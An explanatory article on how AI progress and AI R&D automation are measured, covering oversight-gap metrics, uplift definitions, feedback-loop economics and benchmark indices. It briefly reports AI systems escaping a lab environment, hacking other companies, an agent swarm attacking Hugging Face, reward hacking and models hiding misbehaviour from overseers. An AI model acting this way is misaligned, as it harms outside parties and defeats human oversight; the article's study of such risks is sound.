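# Measuring the pace of AI development: research done by AI, compute spent on safety, and other indicators

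## What is being measured, and why outsiders cannot see it

Measuring the pace of AI development means estimating how fast the most capable AI systems are improving and how much of the work behind that improvement AI now does itself. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs. Most of their work is not public, so governments, researchers and other outsiders judge it from indicators such as test scores, staff surveys, records of how much code AI wrote and accounts of how a lab uses its computing power. Interest in these indicators rose sharply in 2026, when senior people at the labs began to argue publicly that frontier development might have to slow down.

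### How labs make a frontier model

A lab's basic resource is compute, the processing power of very large collections of specialised chips. Labs use it to train models, run experiments and run finished models (inference). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a deliberately simplified account of how a developer makes a model: it builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a huge unstructured dataset, and then applies other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities.

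In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm compares them with the actual next tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make better predictions slightly more likely. The model acquires whatever helps it predict, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming it in. Developers can measure the improvement in prediction without knowing which new abilities will come with it.

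Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models get much of their ability to reason at length and to work as agents (systems that carry out many steps on a computer without a person directing each one) from this stage. It also causes some of their problems, because a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

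A great deal of experimental work accompanies these training runs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides AI R&D into four activities: finding and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It counts safety and security research as part of AI R&D, alongside work to make models more capable. It defines AI R&D automation as the use of AI to carry out any part of this work, from suggesting a hypothesis to running the whole sequence with teams of artificial researchers.

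The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point, because people still had a large advantage in choosing goals. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the term for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible only because the term has a different meaning in each.

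The last step is release, when the lab tests the model, adds safeguards against misuse and opens access to customers. It usually publishes a document of test results, called a system card, at the same time.

### Pace, automation, safety effort and risk

Public debate about AI progress often conflates four quantities that can change independently. Pace is how fast the best models' capabilities improve. The extent of automation is the share of AI R&D that AI does. Safety effort is the staff time or compute a lab devotes to making its systems safe and keeping them under control. Risk is how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be.

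AI development can speed up without much help from automation. OpenAI reported a steep improvement in its models' prediction scores during 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Amodei names AI's ability to build AI as the main driver of the much faster progress he has seen since about the summer. They are looking at different companies and somewhat different quantities, so both may be right. But if OpenAI's account of its own progress is correct, fast progress is not proof that automation is driving it.

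Heavy automation might also yield only a modest speed-up. Agents might write every line of a lab's code while the researchers still wait for the same chips to finish the same experiments. Chan and colleagues list such compute bottlenecks among the reasons this might happen, along with the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work.

Safety effort is an input, and a lab can increase it without getting safer models. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure. If a model hides its misbehaviour, researchers can't tell whether a technique worked or only taught the model to hide.

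Risk depends on things that the other three quantities leave out, including what models are inclined to do and which defences exist by the time a dangerous ability arrives. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting, which could help defenders predict how and when someone might use AI to build a weapon of mass destruction. Automation leaves the world better defended at any given level of threat if forecasting is easier to automate than weapons expertise, but the same acceleration does harm if weapons expertise is easier to automate. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but in Amodei's view a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment (a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended) could have caused a catastrophe. On that argument, risk grows with capability even if models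 behave no worse.

### Why releases are a late and partial signal

AI labs use their models internally for some time before the public can. On a chart of its engineers' code output, Anthropic marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, first under "internal access" and again at release. Between those two points, its staff were building AI with a model the public could not test. If AI speeds up AI R&D, it does so first inside the labs, because their researchers get the strongest models before anyone else.

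Companies never release some of their models, and a long gap between releases may mean slow progress or a model held back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that one could argue, from released models alone, that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks this argument fails once internal models are included. He is a committed participant in the debate and expects fast progress to end badly, but his point about the data does not depend on that forecast. Two people can draw different trends from the same company's models if only one of them knows about the unreleased ones.

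Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

Even complete access to every released model would not show outsiders how much AI is speeding up AI development. Public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure what a model can do on those tasks, and Anthropic concedes that they cannot reveal this speedup. The evidence has to come from inside the companies, which have a commercial reason to withhold it. OpenAI, for example, hesitated before publishing its prediction scores because they give competitors a clearer view of where it stands. Inside access does not fully solve the problem either. The non-profit evaluator METR examined Anthropic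 in the autumn, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### The oversight gap and the fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, before most of this inside evidence existed. They propose what to measure but report no new measurements. Their central idea is that automation can change AI progress (both its overall rate and the balance between safety and capabilities) and, at the same time, what they call the oversight gap.

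By their definition, people have oversight of AI R&D to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight people achieve. Oversight capacity is the expertise, working hours and monitoring tools that a lab could use for oversight. A lab with plenty of capacity can still have a wide gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

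Suppose, for example, that a team produces 100 code changes a week that need careful review, and reviews 80 of them. The gap is 20. Agents then raise the number of changes to 300, and an AI review tool helps the team review 200 of them properly. The team does far more oversight than before, but the gap has grown to 100.

Automation may widen or narrow the gap in practice, and Chan and colleagues describe how it could do either. It could narrow the gap because agents leave logs and written reasoning that human work does not, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which employees would not tolerate. Automating routine work also frees researchers to supervise, though Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers may spend the time on capabilities instead. Automation could widen the gap because automated researchers produce more work per hour that needs checking, and people who no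 longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it. A lab that needs fewer researchers may also leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a few people.

The gap has no natural unit. Chan and colleagues focus on changes and avoid setting an absolute level of demand, since people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for it. Their 14 metrics are grouped below by what they track and numbered as in the paper.

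| Tracks | Metric | What a lab or outsider would record | Part of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 12. Distribution of compute usage | Compute spent on each kind of R&D activity | – |
| Automation | 13. Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | – |
| Automation, AI progress | 1. AI R&D evaluations | Model scores on tasks such as replicating papers | – |
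| Automation, AI progress | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | – |
| Automation, AI progress, oversight | 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Demand |
| Automation, AI progress, oversight | 6. Staff surveys | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | Capacity |
| Automation, AI progress, oversight | 11. Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Capacity, achieved |
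| Automation, oversight | 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions on training runs or deployment | Achieved, demand |
| Automation, oversight | 8. Researcher time allocation | Share of working time per activity | Achieved |
| Automation, oversight | 14. AI permission lists | Actions open to AI at each level of human approval | Demand |
| Oversight | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberately staged sabotage that a lab's systems catch | Capacity |
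| Oversight | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Sabotage, deception and reward hacking in tests | Demand |
| Oversight | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI output with defects, by level of review | Achieved, demand |
| Oversight | 10. AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts in real work | Demand |

Most of these metrics are hard to interpret alone. A fall in headcount might come from automation or a funding squeeze, and headcount could well rise until automation is complete, because AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Compute efficiency improves with better algorithms, better data or larger training runs. Recorded subversion incidents would fall if models behaved better or got better at evading detection. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the metrics in combination. For example, growing use of AI in high-stakes decisions would concern them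 much more if defects in AI output were also rising.

Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results and staff surveys as easy to collect and not very sensitive. They expect labs with strong benchmark results to publish them voluntarily, while weak results may go unpublished. High-stakes decisions, defect rates and subversion incidents bear most directly on the oversight gap, but they are harder to record and much more awkward to disclose. If publication is voluntary, the public record will probably show more about how capable the models are than about how well anyone supervises them. For several of the sensitive metrics, the paper recommends confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

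### The calls for pacing in 2026

A proposal researchers made in March became a political matter over the summer. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The letter did not ask for a pause, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* (2026) points out. OpenAI and Anthropic told Gold they agreed with the letter's general aim.

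Tools for pacing AI development depend on measurement. For example, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI R&D activities that pose severe risks, with incentives for labs to move resources elsewhere once they exceed a threshold. Applying such a rule requires an agreed way to measure how much automated research a lab does.

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for slowing capability improvements now. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each lab with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He calls the first step key to verifying any commitment on pace, and Anthropic adopted it without waiting for the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported a slower pace but argued that the companies would manage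 it themselves, while President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) appeared five days after the essay and presents three measurements from inside the company: how much of its AI R&D the AI performs, how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The first falls under the extent of automation and the second under oversight. The third resembles metric 12 in the GovAI list. Chan and colleagues wanted compute accounts as a sign of automation, because automation might shift compute towards running AI systems inside the lab. Anthropic also uses them to show how much compute goes to safety. None of the three measures risk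 or directly measures the pace of capability gains.

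## How AI's share of research relates to the speed of research

Of Anthropic's three measurements, the share of research done by AI is the one readers are most likely to mistake for a measure of speed. Anthropic put that share at 26% for August 2026, which does not mean that its research went 26% faster. Nor would a lab where AI did 90% of the work necessarily move ten times as fast. The effect on speed depends on how long AI takes to do its part, what staff do with the time they save, and how much of the work has to wait for available chips.

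### Amdahl's law

A rule from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the simplest conversion. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a new tool makes a fraction *p* of it *s* times as fast while leaving the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 26% of the work (*p* = 0.26) and finishes it instantly, the second term is zero and the whole job goes 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. If AI is only four times as fast as people at that 26%, the job goes 1.24 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at four times the speed, the new time is 0.1 + 0.225 = 0.325, so the job goes about 3.1 times as fast. Even with instant AI, the limit at 90% is ten, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. The limit rises much faster as AI's share approaches 100%. Going from 20%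 to 26% raises it from 1.25 to 1.35, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20.

Anthropic reported in June that human code review became the new bottleneck once agents were producing more code. Staff with capable models also came up with far more projects and tools than the company could pursue.

However, the 1.35 figure depends on two false assumptions. The first is that AI's share of the work takes no time. Agents run for hours, and someone has to set the task and check the result, so the speedup on a fixed workload is smaller than 1.35.

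The formula also assumes that the workload is fixed. In it, *p* is a share of the work as it was before the tool arrived, which can't be found by counting today's work. Suppose a lab's work used to take 100 hours, of which 90 could only be done by people and 10 were spent tidying up code. With agents, tidying takes almost no human time, so the lab now does as much of it as a person could do in 32 hours. Measured in human hours, AI does 26% of the work (32 hours out of 122). But the old workload goes only 1.11 times as fast, and the other 22 hours' worth is tidying that nobody used to think worth doing. Anthropic gives a real example. In April 2026 its Claude model shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have done this work without AI, so the fixes, though useful, did not bring the next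 model four years closer.

A changing workload can also make the law too pessimistic. Amdahl's law assumes that research tasks are done in fixed proportions, but a real lab can do more of the tasks that AI has sped up and fewer of those that are still slow, for instance by running ten quick tests instead of debating the design of one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the ceiling for this case. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research goes at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times as fast, where σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily one task can replace another. With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.61, the value in the paper's calibration, the ceiling when AI can do 26% of the tasks rises from 1.35 to about 2.2.

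However, the supply of AI labour is limited by the chips it runs on. In Tadepalli's model, if a lab's chips supply AI labour equal to half its human workforce, research capacity peaks at 1.5 times the human level, which it reaches once AI can do a third of the tasks. Beyond that point, models that can do more kinds of task only spread the same chips more thinly, so the share of tasks AI can do could rise from a third to two thirds with no gain in speed.

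### What "uplift" can mean

Productivity figures raise a similar difficulty because people use "uplift" to mean several different quantities. Ryan Greenblatt separates them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a March poll in which Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain.

His preferred measure is serial labour acceleration. This is the X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and losing it but having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. Parallel labour acceleration is defined the same way, but with X times as many equally skilled staff instead of faster staff. For the same X, more staff are worth much less than faster staff, because extra people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. For example, if the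 value of a workforce grew with the square root of its size, quadrupling the staff would be worth only as much as doubling everyone's speed.

Individual uplift is a separate measure. A programmer who codes four times as fast with AI, but codes for only half the day, gets through the day's work 1.6 times as fast by Amdahl's law. Someone asked about their own productivity may report either number. Greenblatt uses "current work acceleration" for how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. This measure has the same flaw as the share of work done by AI, since last week's work includes tasks the company took on because AI made them easy. A commenter on the post at Redwood Research calls both measures relatively useless for that reason. The commenter considers even serial acceleration imperfect, because sped-up staff without AI would still write less code than normal staff with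 it, and would spend their time on other things.

Forecasts depend heavily on which definition is used. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic was a serial acceleration of about 1.55x. If he believed the figure was 4x, his median forecast for the time until a fully automated coder would drop from four years to about 1.3 years.

### From faster labour to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for serial acceleration does not measure the rate of AI progress, because research also uses compute. A common simplification holds compute fixed and makes the rate of progress proportional to labour raised to some power *a*. Doubling labour would then double the rate of progress if *a* were 1, and leave it unchanged if *a* were 0.

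Any claim about how much labour acceleration it takes to double progress implies a value of *a*, equal to ln 2 / ln(acceleration). Greenblatt's post contains three such claims. He thinks about 5x would be enough. He understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about 8x. He takes Anthropic to require about 40x, because the company observed a 4x uplift and its system card for Mythos Preview put the uplift needed for a doubling at roughly ten times that.

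| Claim, as Greenblatt gives it | Labour acceleration that doubles progress | Implied *a* | Progress if labour is 1.55x as fast | Progress if labour is 4x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His own estimate | 5x | 0.43 | 1.21x | 1.82x |
| AI Futures Project model | 8x | 0.33 | 1.16x | 1.59x |
| Anthropic's remark | 40x | 0.19 | 1.09x | 1.30x |

The power law is only an illustration, and none of the three parties necessarily believes in it. In his own calculation, Greenblatt assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so 4x labour makes algorithmic progress about 2.15x as fast. He also assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and that the remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly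 1.75x as fast, and doubling it would take about 5.3x labour.

He isn't sure of the 0.55 exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, his formula requires between 3.7x and 21x the labour for a doubling, which includes the AI Futures figure but not the 40x. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for the formula to give 40x.

Part of the remaining gap may come from a difference in what the figures measure. The 40x figure treats the staff's fourfold estimate as serial labour acceleration, and Greenblatt doubts that it is. If the true acceleration was nearer his estimate of 1.55x, ten times as much is about 16x, which is within his range. He allows that Anthropic may have meant only that progress would double once its survey answer reached 40, whatever the survey measures. In that case, the two sides could agree about how research works even though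 their published thresholds differ by a factor of eight.

### Whether compute caps the effect

If the exponent is constant, enough labour can produce any amount of progress. People who expect a compute bottleneck reject this implication because they believe researchers eventually have to test ideas in large experiments, however fast they think.

Economists express the disagreement through the elasticity of substitution again, this time between labour and compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, so clever design can replace experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. For example, with equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 and compute held fixed, 4x labour yields 1.6x research effort, 40x yields 1.95x, and no amount of labour reaches 2x. (The formula is Amdahl's law with half the original time spent on compute.) At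 an elasticity of exactly 1, the power-law case, the same increases in labour yield 2x and 6.3x, and there is no limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if labs use far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, then one can replace the other. By this measure, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

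A second version of the analysis counts compute in near-frontier experiments. Frontier experiments need more chips as models grow, so their price rose faster than wages even as the price of computation fell. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

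Neither number is very reliable, because both rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the result, but a ratio that varied over the decade would, especially in the second version. Still, the data show that the dispute is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an open question. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

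Models of AI progress differ sharply on how AI's share of research relates to the speed of research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute and leave out labour. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so progress slows if growth in the chip supply slows.

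Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a lab with the same compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less algorithmic progress should expect a lab with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The thought experiment shows that labour matters, but it doesn't follow that adding labour would greatly speed up progress. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a fortieth reduces research effort by about 95%, while multiplying it by forty doesn't quite double it. Someone who accepts that the first lab would be much slower but denies that the second would be much faster has to believe that today's labs happen to be near the point beyond which extra labour adds little. That is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence, given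 how much compute per researcher has changed over the past decade.

A randomised experiment comparing the progress of teams given different amounts of labour and compute could help settle the question. Cunningham and eight other economists, whose model is described next, suggest this but note that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

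### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The gain described so far is a one-off, in which labour speeds up by some factor and progress by a smaller one. But faster progress also produces better AI, which speeds up research again. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when this loop can keep accelerating on its own. Instead of the disputed term "recursive self-improvement", they use "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or chips.

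They describe each step of the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms

Growth speeds up if this value is above 1, because each round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next, and dies away if it is below 1. Even a strong feedback loop can therefore fail to sustain itself.

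Two of the three factors have rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. They assume that both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They take the third factor to be about 6.5, meaning that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. With these estimates, the loop keeps going only if research effort also grows 2.7-fold over those 6.5 points, or about 15% per point.

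The estimate of how much uplift each point actually added is improvised. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering. If uplift rose from nothing to the 4x that staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added about 9%, well below 15%. The 4x is very likely too high, and it describes labour, which is only one input to research. Using Greenblatt's 1.55x instead, each point added less than 3%.

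This suggests that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, but the 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year once every stage of training is counted. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7% per point, which 9% would meet. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, so if most of the gain came with the latest few points, those points may have already exceeded 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to capability to be rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note published by METR (2026), two of them call the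 calibration very loose and a first draft.

The loop could also start and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible causes: shortages of human labour, of data, and of compute for experiments, training, or running the AI researchers themselves. AI may also speed up only some of the algorithms that training depends on. For example, if chips already run at 50% efficiency, perfecting the code that keeps them busy can at most double their output. Progress would then speed up only until the parts AI can't improve limit further gains. Or AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms and solving mathematics while its usefulness elsewhere grows at the old pace. An outsider watching a lab's research indicators would see the rapid gains and might wrongly infer that AI was improving as quickly elsewhere. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for chips and data, and this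 separate loop could speed up progress without any automated research.

Other estimates of the return to research suggest that acceleration is more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate what this would mean if AI did all AI R&D and nothing else limited progress: each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today. For two of the three areas, however, the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have required more compute.

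Tadepalli doesn't assume full automation, and his answer is less certain. His model has two returns where the others have one, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. Capability has to improve fast enough that the tasks still left to people don't limit overall progress, and efficiency (research output per unit of compute on tasks AI already does) has to improve fast enough that the same chips can run a growing AI workforce. From recent trends he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% ranges extend well below 1. Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of his simulations.

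His model leaves out experiments and training runs, so the 49% applies only if neither runs short of compute. The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it improves matters more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it does in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and measuring the share of research done by AI doesn't narrow that range.

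## Benchmark indices and task lengths as measures of speed

Judging whether AI is speeding up its own development requires a measure of how fast models improve, which outsiders usually derive from test scores. A single benchmark is not enough because scores barely move while the test is too hard for every model, climb quickly once models begin to solve it, and flatten out near 100%. Progress on one test would therefore appear to surge in the middle even if models improved at a constant rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, addresses this by combining many tests into one scale. METR instead estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete.

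### From many tests to one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare people who sat different papers. It gives every model an ability, θ, and every benchmark a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. A third number, *a*, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the usual formula, in this case for a mathematics index built on the same principle:

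expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. If an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, a model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has ability 1 and should score about 12% on the hard one. A second model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 50% and so has ability 3. The formula therefore places the two models two units apart, even though they were tested on different benchmarks.

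Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, starting with guesses and adjusting them until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Many scores can be missing, as long as enough models took overlapping sets of tests. Epoch normally leaves out models with fewer than four scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

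One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, and doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work or knowledge. *General capability*, a forum post on finding a meaningful scale for AI ability, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

### The acceleration of 2024

The speed of progress on such an index is the slope of a line through the record scores, in points per year. Dividing a later period's slope by an earlier one's gives an acceleration factor. The units cancel, so the size of a point doesn't matter as long as it is the same across the scale.

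Epoch AI applied this method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted the trend to the 17 that held the record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend, fitted two connected straight lines for each, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.85 times as fast. Epoch rounds this to a 90% acceleration in its summary.

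The exact factor is uncertain. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A single straight line did better in between a tenth and a fifth of the resamples, depending on the criterion. The result also depends on the ECI's scale. If points above 127, which was about the record in April 2024, represent only about half as much improvement as points below it, progress was steady all along. But Epoch also found a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024, in METR's task lengths, which don't depend on the ECI's scale.

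In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve for describing AI progress on four measures, fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and the mathematics index. Two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several steadily steepening curves also did well, so the data don't settle how fast to expect progress to be from here.

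The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A straight line fitted those scores best. Epoch suggests that labs have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

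The public index has risen at a fairly steady rate since then. Epoch's September 2026 update puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points above GPT-5 nearly 13 months earlier, or about 16 points a year.

### One model, two acceleration factors

In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced Anthropic's own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

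Anthropic looks for acceleration by taking only its models that beat all their predecessors, splitting the series at one of them, and fitting a line to each side. It tried the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, which gave a range of results.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
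| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both of the later lines climb about 11 points by the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, one over 134 days and the other over 61. That difference in time accounts for nearly all of the difference between the factors of 1.86 and 4.28. The steeper line covers only two record-setting models, so its slope is very sensitive to when those models were released. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the factor about 2.9. A score four points lower, which is roughly the downward margin of error on Anthropic's later models, would have reduced the factor to about 2.8.

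Neither break is wrong. Epoch avoided the difficulty by excluding breaks near either end of its data, but Anthropic wanted to know about its newest model, so it had to look for a break near the recent end.

Anthropic also removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index using only the data it would have had at earlier release dates. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few were left to measure its score precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths.

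### What the later system cards added

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above that line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the line's slope of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. The Mythos Preview system card had given the slope as 15.7 points a year.

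The next model, Opus 4.8, was also on the old trend, but Anthropic based its score on 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the plotted scores of older models had also changed slightly, and attributes this to the smaller set of evaluations. According to Anthropic's later cards, the company updates its data and refits the whole index for each card, which could also explain the changes.

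These shifts are as large as the gaps between its newest models. The table gives scores, with 95% intervals, from two cards. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the first Opus model above the old trend. The September card is for Claude Mythos 5.1, the latest model that Anthropic placed on the index that month.

| Model | Score in the card of 24 July 2026 | Score in the card of 1 September 2026 |
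|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) |

On a common fit, Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points stronger than Opus 5, but the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the ranking is uncertain. Comparing the scores from each model's own launch card would instead make Mythos 5.1 look slightly weaker.

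All three models are above the line that Anthropic's models followed before Mythos Preview. A one-time jump followed by growth at the old rate could explain this, and so could a permanent acceleration, but an acceleration would take later models further and further above the line. In September Anthropic concluded that the evidence favoured a one-time jump.

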